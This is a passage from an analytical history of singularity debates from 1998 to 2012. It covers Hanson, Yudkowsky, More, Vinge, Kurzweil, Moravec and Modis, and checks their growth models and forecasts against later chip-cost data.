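In his post of 18 September, Hanson asked what Yudkowsky thought drove the doublings. He argued that all of humanity's thinking didn't fit the history, because world population had tripled since 1930 with no matching change in the doubling time, and had grown for most of history without computers existing. If the driver was only the thinking that went into computer hardware, the number of people in that field had risen over half a century, but the doublings had not come proportionately faster. He asked whether anyone had figures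 on this, and doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers the following year would halve the doubling time.

Two decades later, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping chip density doubling at the same pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density had grown at a constant 35% a year, doubling about every two years, according to the American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020). Research productivity on chips fell by 6.8% a year, according to *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

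So Hanson was right about the history. If the rate of progress were proportional to the number of researchers, an 18-fold increase would have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks. But without the extra researchers, the doublings would have slowed. In the working paper that preceded the article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) explained that growth had stayed exponential because rising effort made up for falling productivity.

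These figures also give a value for m, the factor by which each doubling is harder than the one before. If productivity falls by 6.8% a year and a doubling takes two years, each doubling requires about 15% more work than the last, so m is about 1.15. The table shows how different values of m affect Yudkowsky's series.

| Work per doubling, compared with the one before | First four doublings (years) | Time to infinite speed |
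|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 15% more (chips) | 2, 1.15, 0.66, 0.38 | 4.7 years |
| 50% more | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | never |
| Two and a half times as much | 2, 2.5, 3.1, 3.9 | never |

On the most literal reading, the evidence Hanson asked for would delay the point at which Yudkowsky's projection reaches infinity by only about eight months. Ideas were getting harder to find, but far too slowly to stop a loop in which every doubling of the hardware also doubles the research force. The number of human researchers took more than forty years to grow 18-fold, an increase Yudkowsky's machines would achieve in a little over four doublings of the hardware.

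The literal reading favors Yudkowsky too much, though. The chip companies that hired all those people also gave them more laboratories, equipment and test runs. A machine that only thinks faster gets none of these, and if they were as necessary as the people, a shortage of them would soon hold up progress. Difficulty may also not keep increasing at its past rate as components approach the size of atoms. The reading could also err in the other direction, since 18 researchers may have duplicated some of each other's work, in which case the problems got less than 18 times harder.

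A larger gap is that Bloom and colleagues measured how hard it was to put more transistors on a chip, not how hard it was to make a researcher more capable. Alexander Chislenko had warned about this in 1998, writing that if people could already model the intelligence of a small insect, a millionfold increase in memory and speed would give them "a lot of very fast insects", and going further would take better designs. Eugene Leitl had complained on the list in 1996 that his old home computer started in about a second and was ready to program, while its far more powerful successor needed a lot of software before he could begin. Yudkowsky avoided the problem by starting his series with machines that already matched human engineers. For those machines, the relevant m is the one for AI research, which researchers have only recently tried to estimate.

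### More's surge

Max More thought most sceptics were wrong to doubt that anyone would build an AI of human ability. He was sure that somebody eventually would. He doubted the assumptions that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically, and that the world would then change completely within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

More granted that once a human-level AI existed, people could probably make it run faster easily. But he thought it would still have a limited imagination and difficulty with long chains of reasoning. A few such minds would make little visible difference. Millions working together would bring "impressively swift improvements", though not a break with the past. He also asked why they should be able to raise their own intelligence, when the humans who studied intelligence had not managed to raise theirs. An AI might think faster than one human, but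 a community of humans could keep up by dividing the work. Without better ideas about intelligence, speed would not help much. More thought enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

A hundred people can't finish an argument faster by dividing it up if each step depends on the one before. A mind that runs a million times faster than a human one, however, gets through steps that would take a human fifty years in under half an hour.

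The failure of human researchers to improve themselves is also weak evidence, because they can't copy a brain, alter one part and see what happens, as programmers can with an AI. More's argument about ideas was stronger. If the missing ideas come from experience rather than from thinking harder, fast thinkers will run out of material. He also conceded to the other side that the step from superintelligence to something even better would probably be easier than the first step.

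More argued that even if superintelligence arrived in one leap, its effects on the world would be gradual, and he listed several things that would slow them down.

More argued that even a fast mind has to conduct experiments and wait for the results, and that physical changes take time. He allowed one exception, which was if "full-blown nanotechnology and robotics", meaning machines able to build almost anything molecule by molecule, arrived before the superintelligence did. Nick Bostrom's comment made this exception the main issue, because he expected a superintelligence to develop such machines quickly itself. Even without them, he thought, important features of the world could change radically in a very short time. If people had nanotechnology but no superintelligence, he expected them to need several years before they made most things that way, because the design problems would be huge.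 Much of the disagreement was about how long the work would take a superintelligence, and neither man offered evidence about that.

A superintelligence would need plenty of money to change the world drastically. It could presumably earn some, but only by selling to customers who decide and pay at ordinary speed.

Max More said he looked forward to becoming a superintelligence, but didn't think he could change the world single-handedly even then. He would need other people, companies and machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace, though he would pull them along a little. Anders Sandberg gave a reason to expect this. As knowledge grows, a large project needs more kinds of specialist, so a small group can't easily get far ahead of everybody else in everything. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely lay somewhere between the population of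 a small nation and the entire world economy. His guess was for human specialists, who each take decades to train. One machine that could learn every speciality, or copies of it that each learned one, would make the minimum much smaller.

More's best historical evidence that institutions would slow the change was the computer. Businesses had used computers widely for decades, but their productivity had clearly improved only in the few years before 1998, as they reorganised their work around the machines. He expected the same "stickiness" to hold back superintelligence. The precedent is strong for existing companies and for technology that people must learn to use, but weaker for a machine that can do the reorganising, or for new firms that start with such machines and have nothing to reorganise.

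Vinge raised a related doubt in his answer to Sandberg. He thought the world was entering an era of "throw-away" infrastructure, in which new technology would be so much better and so easy to install that people would have to adopt it even where they had invested heavily in the old. He added that the owners of the old technology might see this as an enormous disaster.

These brakes all limit speed in the same way as waiting for experiments. If a tenth of the work in a field has to proceed at the old pace, doing the rest instantly makes the field only ten times faster. More's brakes therefore rule out a vertical curve unless somebody removes all of them, but they allow a very steep one, since a tenfold speed-up would fit a century of change into ten years. They also act mainly on the outside world. A superintelligence that improved its own software would need no customers and few institutions,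 so a sudden jump in intelligence could come before a slower change in everything else. More accepted this possibility when he wrote that the effects would be continuous even if superintelligence arrived discontinuously.

He thought the speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. He believed they would most likely come from combining humans and machines more closely, in which case they might spread quickly, but he thought even this would only make change faster. He ended with "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity", and added that in case he was wrong he would tighten his seatbelt and treat all computers with the greatest respect.

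### Friction, and the curve people happen to be watching

Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, wrote one of the shortest comments. He said that a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that such terms always exist because nothing works perfectly. A child's swing illustrates this. If someone pushes it in time with its own rhythm, it goes higher forever in the simplest equations, which leave out friction, but any friction limits its height.

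Hyperbolic growth is harder to tame. Add a resistance proportional to x to the simplest hyperbolic equation:

dx/dt = kx² − cx

If x starts above c/k, it still becomes infinite at a finite date. Take a quantity that starts out growing at 5% a year and would reach infinity in 20 years. A resistance that removes 2% a year delays the infinity to about year 25 and doesn't prevent it. A resistance of 6% a year makes the quantity shrink from the beginning. To guarantee a finite result from any starting point, the resistance has to grow faster than the growth it opposes, as in

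dx/dt = kx² − cx³

which levels off at x = k/c. So Benford's claim is true if the obstacles multiply as things speed up. More's institutions might behave like that, since people tend to resist harder the more a change disrupts them. A constant rate of breakdowns would not be enough.

The resistance Benford expected was partly social. He thought most of humanity would take no part in the Singularity and would barely notice it. A small group might pass out of sight, but it would depend on everyone else for its physical needs and would have to defend them against "outraged humanity". Vinge was curious to see what form the resistive term would take. He said there might be obstacles nobody had guessed, and some apparently fixed barriers might turn out to be misconceptions. He disagreed only that the group would remain dependent, because he thought the new minds would soon have their own infrastructure.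 That is also the natural reply to most of More's brakes, although Vinge didn't estimate how long building the infrastructure would take.

Chislenko no longer believed in a single moment after which development would speed up infinitely or break off. In recent history, he wrote, people had been excited first by population and then by energy consumption, and growth in both had slowed. Next came expansion into space, but people turned to computer memory and speed before it had time to slow. He suspected that observers naturally pay most attention to whatever is "just about to peak", because those are the hottest trends of the moment, and then see all of history as preparation for that one explosion. To him, extending a trend without studying its causes was only a mental exercise, like the calculation he had once done with his son of how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height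 kept doubling every five years.

Chislenko's warning is a good reason to distrust any curve that seems special because it happens to be rising now, but it doesn't help predict when a particular curve will flatten. Clock speeds, one of the measures people were watching in 1998, stopped rising steeply within about ten years. Total computing power kept growing because engineers used more processors in parallel.

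Vinge agreed that people behave as Chislenko described, and that engineers do too when they use fast progress in one area to make up for slow progress in another. He still thought computing was a special case because, fashionable or not, it was plausibly connected with superhuman intelligence. Energy and rockets had no such connection with the intelligence that produces inventions. This is a fair answer if more computing leads to better minds, but if it only makes insect-level minds faster, computing belongs on Chislenko's list with energy and rockets.

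### Vinge's three outcomes

Peter McCluskey, another of the thirteen commenters, thought the word "singularity" was causing some of the trouble. In his view, the idea helped people stop expecting the future to follow a straight line and expect an S-curve instead. But the word's mathematical associations encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to imagine a square wave, which jumps directly from one level to another. He suggested "the transcendence" as a replacement. Vinge liked the suggestion and agreed that the greatest weakness of "singularity" was its hint of something going infinite, which he "certainly did not mean". Vinge made the same point to Benford and Broderick.

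Vinge told More that he expected the transition to be "superfast", and referred him to the comparison with natural selection. He hoped for a slow transition, which he said would be "ever so much safer". He also described how the arms race he feared between two states might end. Each state is convinced that whoever builds a superhuman mind first wins for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race comes down to a few final hours in which both take enormous risks. Vinge thought this might cause human extinction.

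In the message the list received on 16 September, he divided the future into three outcomes for planning purposes: the Singularity doesn't happen, or nobody can recognise it; a hard takeoff; and a soft takeoff. He then ranked some scenarios by likelihood, with the time of the bet (just before eleven in the morning, Pacific time, on 15 September 1998) and a remark that betting was "really foolish":

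1. a very hard takeoff in a system spread across a huge number of small, networked computers
2. no Singularity, because programmers never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity
3. intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman"

In his book *Metaman*, Gregory Stock described humanity and its machines as a single global organism. Vinge thought this version of the singularity would probably be a very gentle takeoff. At an AI conference in 1982, an audience member had told him that it had happened centuries ago. He expected intelligence amplification to develop slowly too, but said it could become explosive once it worked, and might grow unnoticed out of research that didn't seem relevant to the public.

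The two most likely scenarios on Vinge's list are opposites, a very sudden Singularity and none at all, but he thought both depended on whether programmers turned to biological methods. If they did, enormous quantities of hardware would already be available, and the change could be abrupt. He ranked the gentle outcome he hoped for last among those he named. He attached no probabilities, so the ranking doesn't show whether he thought a very hard takeoff was more likely than not, or only a little more likely than the other scenarios.

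On 11 September, Yudkowsky told Hanson that Vinge's idea was correct but "too abstract to be analyzed", and that people would only trade analogies until someone proposed a specific model. Hanson replied that he had wanted Vinge to defend his claims. If Vinge couldn't or wouldn't, Hanson would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported his vision "with a coherent analysis". Hanson gave up on 16 September, complaining that Vinge was "not willing to elaborate on or defend" his opinions about timing.

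The complaint is too harsh about when superhuman machines would arrive. Vinge had defended his date in 1993 with the hardware trend and a range of estimates of the brain's computing power. That defence was weak on software, but anyone could check it. Hanson was right to fault Vinge on how fast things would change afterwards. Vinge's comparison with natural selection gives a reason to expect faster progress but no way to calculate how much faster. It fits a transition of two months about as well as one of fifty years, and he did not try to narrow the range in his replies. His critics had no measured rates either. Max More did not estimate how much the obstacles he described would slow change, and Hanson's appeal to the historical trend assumed that machines able to do research would not change it. But Vinge was the one who had put a very hard takeoff at the top of his list, and in the exchange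 he gave no reason to expect a hard takeoff rather than a soft one.

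## More, Kurzweil and Moravec on infinite versus exponential growth, 2001 to 2002

Nobody in the 1998 discussion had a measured rate for the change they were arguing about. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had developed a reading machine for the blind, tried to supply one. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology accelerates along curves smooth enough to predict when future machines would arrive. That February, a member copied the essay to the Extropians' list under the subject line *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*. A year later Kurzweil debated it with Max More, who in 1998 had predicted a surge instead of a Singularity.

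Kurzweil's interest in trends was practical at first. In a talk for the website Edge in March 2001, he said most inventors fail because the market isn't ready for what they make, and he compared inventing to catching a wave at the right time.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law starts from a feedback loop in which people use their best tools to make the next ones, so each stage of technology takes less time to develop than the last. He argued that a second loop makes the growth rate itself grow, because a technology attracts more money as it gets cheaper and better. He also applied the law to biology. The first cells took billions of years to develop, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands.

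Kurzweil accepted that no single method, or "paradigm", improves forever. Each follows an S-curve, and he expected engineers to run out of ways to shrink transistors on flat chips by 2019. But he argued that a new paradigm takes over when the old one is exhausted, so the S-curves join into a continuing exponential. Computing had already changed paradigms four times, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

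For evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed that $1,000 bought in 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth makes a straight line, but his points curved upwards. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2000. He fitted this formula, in which S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

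log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

This is the best part of the essay, because anyone can check the speeds and prices of old computers. The explanation is less well supported. Joined S-curves show how growth can outlast any one technology if a successor appears, but they don't explain why one should appear on time. Four past successes are encouraging, but Solomonoff had already admitted that trusting in undiscovered technologies is a kind of faith.

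Kurzweil also claimed that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade. He calculated that the next 25 years would bring a century of progress at the 2001 rate, and that the whole twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of it. Both figures apply the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate doubles continuously, the century of progress takes 30 years, and the twenty-first century contains a little under 15,000 years' worth. A bigger problem is that progress in general has no unit, so nobody knows how to count it the way they count calculations per second.

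Kurzweil defined the Singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, and said that growth rates would stay finite. An exponential curve has no such phase, but change can still become too fast for a particular observer to follow. His Singularity therefore has a date only for people whose ability to keep up stays fixed, and he expected most people to improve theirs by merging with machines.

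### What More now meant by a surge

People used the word "Singularity" so differently that More gave three definitions in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, an exchange published in February 2002. The first was the familiar *wall*, or prediction horizon. Some people gave the wall a fixed date, often about 2035, while others expected it to move forward with the viewer.

In the *AI-Singularity*, which More also named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, superintelligent AI immediately follows human-level AI. The machines leave humans behind unless they are kind enough to raise people to their level by moving human minds into computers. More's last definition was the *surge*, which he had earlier contrasted with the Singularity but now counted as one kind of Singularity.

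The idea of the surge had also broadened. In 1998 it was a forecast of how quickly superintelligence would change the world. By 2002 it meant leaving the human condition altogether for a life without ageing, with far greater intelligence and with control over one's own body and emotions. But More expected people to make this change in stages rather than all at once. He thought they would probably stop ageing before they became superintelligent. He also thought superintelligence was more likely to come from networks of people and computers, or from closer links between the two, than from a single runaway machine.

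More also accepted most of Vinge's claim that people could not understand the world after the Singularity. He wrote that posthuman life would probably be "largely if not completely incomprehensible" to the people of his own day. But he still rejected the claim that the Singularity would arrive suddenly. The two positions are consistent if people change in stages. A child of five can't follow a university lecture, but many children gradually become able to as they grow up.

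More objected to Vinge's talk of change in the blink of an eye because it sounded like a religious rapture, and he worried about "Passive Singularitarians" who would wait for technology to rescue them.

### Brakes and dates

Max More still expected institutions to slow the change, and he now had examples from his work with businesses. Many projects to introduce software for managing customer relations failed even though the software worked, because the companies hadn't changed their routines or their employees' incentives. Electricity and the telephone had taken decades to have widespread effects, and programming tools had improved slowly too. He argued that different parts of technology and society advance at different speeds, and that the slow parts hold back the fast ones.

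Kurzweil replied that rigid institutions were like stones in a stream, with the water flowing around them. He said that people who still ploughed with oxen had not slowed down Intel, and that companies that couldn't adapt would lose to more adaptable competitors.

The example of the oxen is a good answer when the slow part and the fast part don't depend on each other. Intel can design a processor without the ploughman, but a company that wants to sell him a robot needs him to buy it. Kurzweil was mostly describing how fast people would invent things, while More was mostly describing how fast those inventions would change the world.

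Kurzweil's own estimates for software support More. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while processor performance per dollar doubled every year. From 2002 to 2029, programmers would then become about 23 times as productive, and a dollar would buy more than a hundred million times as much computing. If a thinking machine needs both software and hardware, the slower progress in software determines when it arrives. Kurzweil proposed copying the brain, so that nobody would have to invent the software of intelligence from nothing. He said researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen of its several hundred regions, and he expected them to finish before 2030.

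More admitted he couldn't model his brakes, and guessed that they might delay the transition by two years or by twenty. He also thought they would loosen near the end, once people understood their own minds well enough to adjust them. Kurzweil's curves might then overstate early progress and understate the last stage. More didn't mention that this would make his surge more sudden than Kurzweil's, since a process that starts late and then catches up is steeper at the end.

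Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge couldn't tell its conversation from a human's, and he had bet Mitchell Kapor on it. He put the Singularity at around 2045. More's best guess was around the middle of the century, so Kurzweil remarked that they might be only five years apart. But More gave a range from 2020 to 2100 and said he trusted general trends more than dates. Kurzweil thought the trends were so regular that two world wars had not disrupted them, and that the Great Depression showed up only as a slight deviation in economic growth.

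### The double exponential that was not one

The model behind Kurzweil's curves has two main quantities. V is computing power per dollar, and W is knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power. Without the constants:

V = W

dW/dt = V

Together these give dW/dt = W, which is ordinary exponential growth. To explain why the growth rate had risen, he added N, the amount that people spend on computers. He let N grow exponentially at a rate of its own, a:

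dW/dt = NW, with N = e^(at)

Both the essay and the dialogue print a solution in which C, b and c are constants:

W = (C^(bt))^(ct)

Kurzweil called this a double exponential, but the expression simplifies to C^(bct²), an exponential of t squared, because raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents. Its percentage growth rate rises linearly, while a double exponential's rises exponentially. If the growth rate doubles in the first 20 years, then after a century it is six times its starting value under linear growth and 32 times under exponential growth.

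The mistake is only in the algebra. The equation he wrote down does have a double exponential solution:

W = W₀ exp((e^(at) − 1)/a)

Here W₀ is the starting value, and exp(x) means e^x. Kurzweil gave a correct double exponential in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. The formula for the 49 machines was a true double exponential from the beginning, so the slip did not affect his dates.

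### Moravec's equations

Moravec thought V = W was too pessimistic, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gave examples. A better algorithm might halve the amount of calculation, a better design might get twice the computing from the same components, and a better circuit might fit twice as many components into the same space. Together they make a computer eight times as useful, not six. If every addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, then

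V = exp(W)

When people did all the research at a steady pace, W rose steadily and V grew exponentially, which is Moore's law. But if computers do all the research, so that dW/dt = V, the solution is

W = ln(−1/t) and V = −1/t

Time counts down to t = 0, when both quantities become infinite, so t = −10 is ten units before that point. Computing power follows dV/dt = V², the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth. Moravec noted that someone who looked at it around t = −1 might mistake it for an exponential.

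He considered it most realistic for people to keep working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them:

dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

Long before t = 0, this curve is almost identical to Moore's law. Computers contribute as much as people when V = 1, at t = −ln 2. The time left until t = 0 equals the time one doubling took when people worked alone. If that doubling took two years, computing power becomes infinite two years after computers match people's contribution, which is half as long as Yudkowsky's series of doublings takes.

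Moravec soon decided that V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching through more knowledge may take more computing. But when he weakened the assumption to V = exp(√W), the formula still produced an infinity. He and Kurzweil agreed that the truth lay between their starting points, and looked for the weakest assumption that would still produce a singularity.

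One candidate was simple. If the power of each computer grows in proportion to knowledge, and the number of computers does too, total computing power is V = W². Moravec added 1 for human effort:

dW/dt = W² + 1, which gives W = tan t

The tangent becomes infinite at t = π/2. Human effort is not the cause, because dW/dt = W² is already hyperbolic.

### Where the boundary lies

V = W gives an exponential and V = W² gives a singularity, but in 1999 Moravec found the cases between them "analytically hard to deal with". In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) solved dx/dt = x^p for powers between 1 and 2. He found that for every power above 1, x reaches infinity at a finite date, though that date gets later as p gets closer to 1.

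Ord's test, whether the integral of dW/f(W) is finite, locates the boundary more closely. For W^p, starting at W = 1, the integral is 1/(p − 1), which is finite for every p above 1. For W ln W it is infinite, so W grows only as a double exponential. But for W(ln W)², starting at W₀ above 1, the integral is 1/ln W₀, so one more factor of ln W is enough to produce a singularity.

The table uses Moravec's versions, which have 1 + ln W in place of ln W so that every curve can start at W = 1 with the same growth rate. One unit of time is how long W would take to grow e-fold (about 2.7 times) at that initial rate.

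| dW/dt | Solution | W at t = 0.9 | W at t = 5 | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | e^t | 2.5 | 148 | never |
| W(1 + ln W) | exp(e^t − 1) | 4.3 | about 10⁶⁴ | never |
| W^1.1 | (10/(10 − t))^10 | 2.6 | 1,024 | t = 10 |
| W² | 1/(1 − t) | 10 | no value | t = 1 |
| W(1 + ln W)² | exp(t/(1 − t)) | 8,103 | no value | t = 1 |

At t = 5, the curve with the power 1.1 has grown about a thousandfold and is halfway to its singularity. The double exponential has already passed 10⁶⁴, though it never reaches a singularity. A quantity that starts out growing at 3% a year reaches infinity in 33 years if the power is 2, but takes more than 3,300 years if the power is 1.01.

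Moravec then multiplied the rate by a further factor, roughly the logarithm of the logarithm, and got a triple exponential, which is still finite at every date. Squaring just that factor brought the singularity back. He wondered what function he would reach if he went on adding factors forever, one "infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity". No such function exists, because the successive factors approach 1 so slowly that their product is infinite for every x above 1.

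### What would decide between a wall and a surge

Kurzweil was struck by how easily the equations produced an infinity, and concluded that the difference between a wall and a surge came from "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions". By a wall he meant an infinite rate of change, whereas More had meant a limit on foresight, which people could reach on any steep curve. The mathematics is relevant only to whether growth becomes infinite.

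In his model, Kurzweil assumes that spending on computers grows at a fixed rate, whatever computers can do. Spending therefore rises only about as fast as the logarithm of knowledge, just slowly enough to avoid a singularity. If spending instead grows in proportion to knowledge, NW becomes W², and a singularity appears.

In 2005 Kurzweil gave his reasons for preferring the double exponential. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and he thought past trends matched a double exponential. He also drew on an argument about networks. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that a network with n users has a value proportional to n². Kurzweil thought n log n was more reasonable, because a user gains something when the internet doubles in size but doesn't gain twice as much. Applied to knowledge, Kurzweil's rule gives

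dW/dt = W + W ln W

which is the double exponential in the table. (He gave the solution as exp(e^t), which solves the equation without the first W. The exact solution is exp(e^t − 1), and the difference is harmless.) Metcalfe's rule would have given W² and a singularity.

The argument from finite matter is sound, but it rules out an endless double exponential too.

The match with past trends decides very little. Kurzweil's formula for the 49 machines gives particular values in 1900, 1950 and 2000, and a hyperbola can pass through all three:

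S = A/(2039.4 − year)^26.3, where A is a constant

Over the century, S grows by a factor of about 250 trillion, and the two curves always stay within a factor of two of each other. Data from forty-nine machines can't reliably distinguish them, even though the hyperbola becomes infinite in 2039 and Kurzweil's formula always stays finite.

It would be more useful to measure the loop itself. This requires knowing how much extra work each doubling of computing power needs, and how much more research gets done when computing power doubles and nothing else changes. Yudkowsky's series had assumed the second number. Growth reaches infinity if the gain in research is consistently larger than the extra work.

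If each doubling of computing power takes 15% more work than the last, as was found for chips, a doubling would have to raise research output by more than 15% for the next one to come sooner. Neither Kurzweil nor Moravec had a figure for this increase in output. It was probably small while people did nearly all the research, and it should rise as machines take over more of the work, unless laboratories or factories become the bottleneck.

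Even exact measurements could show only whether growth was speeding up over the range of computing power already reached. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on what happens at every level above that range, so no measurement can show that it will keep speeding up forever.

### A brain for $1,000

Kurzweil's 2001 forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2023 is easy to check. That speed was his estimate of the brain's capacity, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. In 2005 he halved the estimate but kept the year. This is consistent with his formula, in which computing power doubles in less than a year by 2023, so halving the estimate moves the date by less than a year.

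The research group Epoch AI has estimated the performance of AI chips per dollar. It counts bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number. In early 2023 a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second, so $1,000 bought about 7 × 10¹³ calculations per second with the 8-bit numbers that AI systems often use.

| Chips | 8-bit calculations per second for $1,000 | Times too low for Kurzweil's forecast |
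|---|---|---|
| Average purchase, early 2023 | 7 × 10¹³ | about 290 |
| Average purchase, end of 2025 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | about 110 |
| Best value, Google's TPU v6e | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | about 44 |

The forecast still falls short under other ways of counting. Adjusting for inflation would nearly halve the shortfall, since a dollar of 2000 was worth a little under two dollars of 2025, but these prices leave out the rest of the computer, and 16-bit numbers would double the shortfall. Cheap specialised hardware doesn't help Kurzweil's case either, because his projection already assumed the kind of calculation that neural networks use, which engineers design AI chips to do. He thought it would cost at least a hundred times less than ordinary calculation. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, even Kurzweil's own later data for 2023 fell short of 10¹⁶ by a factor of about a hundred.

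The forecast failed because doubling times stopped shrinking. Kurzweil's formula implies a doubling time of 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2023. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, found a doubling time of 3.7 years near the top of the price-performance range, in data that ran to early 2017. Epoch AI found doubling times of about 2.5 years for graphics processors in general and 2.1 years for those used in machine learning. The doubling time for AI chips has been about 1.7 years since 2023. Computing kept getting cheaper exponentially, as Kurzweil expected, but the growth rate did not keep rising exponentially.

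Kurzweil had said that being wrong about the brain by orders of magnitude would move his dates by only a few years. That is true if the doubling time is eleven months, but at 1.7 years the average AI chip will reach his figure in about 2037, fourteen years later than he predicted.

Spending did not follow his model either. Epoch AI's figures add up to $3.8 billion of AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a sixteenfold rise, while performance per dollar rose two and a half times. Buyers were presumably responding to what AI could do by then, which is the feedback that turns Kurzweil's surge into Moravec's singularity. But this feedback has a limit, because two more sixteenfold increases would bring spending to about half of the world economy.

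The missed date is also weak evidence about when machines will match people, because AI developers don't limit themselves to $1,000 of hardware.

### Vinge and Kurzweil in June 2002

Four months after his dialogue with More, Kurzweil took questions online with Vinge. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*, Vinge and Kurzweil (2002) agreed that how the Singularity looks depends on the observer's position. Vinge, who credited the idea to Moravec, said that no singularity is visible if "you" are riding the curve of improving intellect, but that the transition could be "pretty unknowable" to someone with only human intellect. Kurzweil compared it to a black hole's event horizon, which looks different to someone falling in.

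This is close to what Chislenko had argued in 1998. Vinge resisted the word "horizon" at the time because the person who crossed it might not be the same person afterwards. He still held that objection, and put "you" in quotation marks.

They also agreed that unenhanced people could only use analogies. Vinge thought that comparing an industrial society with an earlier one was much too mild, and that the comparison should span the whole kingdom of life. Kurzweil imagined bacteria debating whether to evolve into humans, and added that bacteria were still doing pretty well. He said that people cannot, by definition, describe processes more intelligent than themselves. That is hard to reconcile with his essay, in which he said people could think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life after the Singularity.

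It is also hard to reconcile with his next forecast, that superintelligences would be the "transcendent servants" of unenhanced people, meeting all their needs with a trivial part of their own capacity. Vinge considered this one of the more plausible scenarios but wasn't convinced that any one was the most likely. He thought ordinary humans might also be useful as a reserve in case technology failed disastrously.

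They differed more on speed. Vinge thought the second and third generations of superhuman machines might follow the first within weeks. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, asked Kurzweil how he could expect superintelligent AI in 2029 but no tear in human understanding until the 2040s. Kurzweil answered that a machine passing the Turing test would not change history at once. People would still have to create many more such machines, develop them into true superintelligences and combine them with nanotechnology.

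That is a soft takeoff of about sixteen years, and it fits Kurzweil's formula, in which computing power per dollar grows about two-million-fold between 2029 and 2045. But the doubling time falls only from about ten months to about eight. His essay had described a thousand scientists, each thinking a thousand times faster than a human, who find ways to think a million times faster, until they make a century of progress in an hour. The formula doesn't include this effect, so on his curve computers keep improving at almost the same rate after machines become able to do an engineer's job in 2029.

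## Whether the historical record points to a singularity, 2000 to 2012

Kurzweil's curve for computing covered one technology over one century. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) extended the argument to everything since the Big Bang. He divided history into six epochs, the first four defined by where information is stored: in atoms and molecules, then in DNA, then in brains, then in human technology. He forecast that technology would merge with human intelligence in the fifth epoch, beginning the Singularity, and that the resulting intelligence would spread from Earth through the universe in the sixth. To connect these forecasts to the past, he offered a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" as evidence that the pace of change had been rising all along.

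### How the countdown chart was made

The chart has one point for each major event between the origin of life and the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Complex cells appeared about two billion years after the first life, and the World Wide Web came fourteen years after the personal computer. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line.

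Kurzweil chose these events himself. To show that the line did not depend on his choice, he added a chart that combined fifteen lists from other sources, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a professional forecaster, had collected the lists for his own papers. He sorted 302 events into 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones, and counted time back from the year 2000.

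In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) acknowledged the weaknesses of this collection. Only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One came without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses, made when he already had the other twelve. One source was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's list came with dates and ran from the Big Bang to the twentieth century.

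He also suspected that milestones might cluster in recent times because people remember recent events more readily. Someone had told him to add Facebook because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. On average, each of his milestones is a little less than half as far in the past as the one before it. A person who picks three events from the past decade, three from the rest of the past century and three from the rest of the past millennium would get much the same pattern, even if history never sped up.

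The straight line also has an awkward mathematical meaning. Let T be the number of years between an event and the chart's zero date, and D the wait until the next event. On this chart, a line that falls at 45 degrees, as this one nearly does, means that

D = cT, so events arrive at a rate of 1/(cT)

where c is a constant. The rate becomes infinite at T = 0. The chart therefore shows hyperbolic growth, although Kurzweil's text is about exponential growth, and it puts the infinity at whatever date the person drawing it has labelled as the present.

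### The missing knee

Kurzweil wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it turns explosive. He gave the example of a man who goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1% of his lake. After seven more doublings, the pads cover the whole lake and the fish have died.

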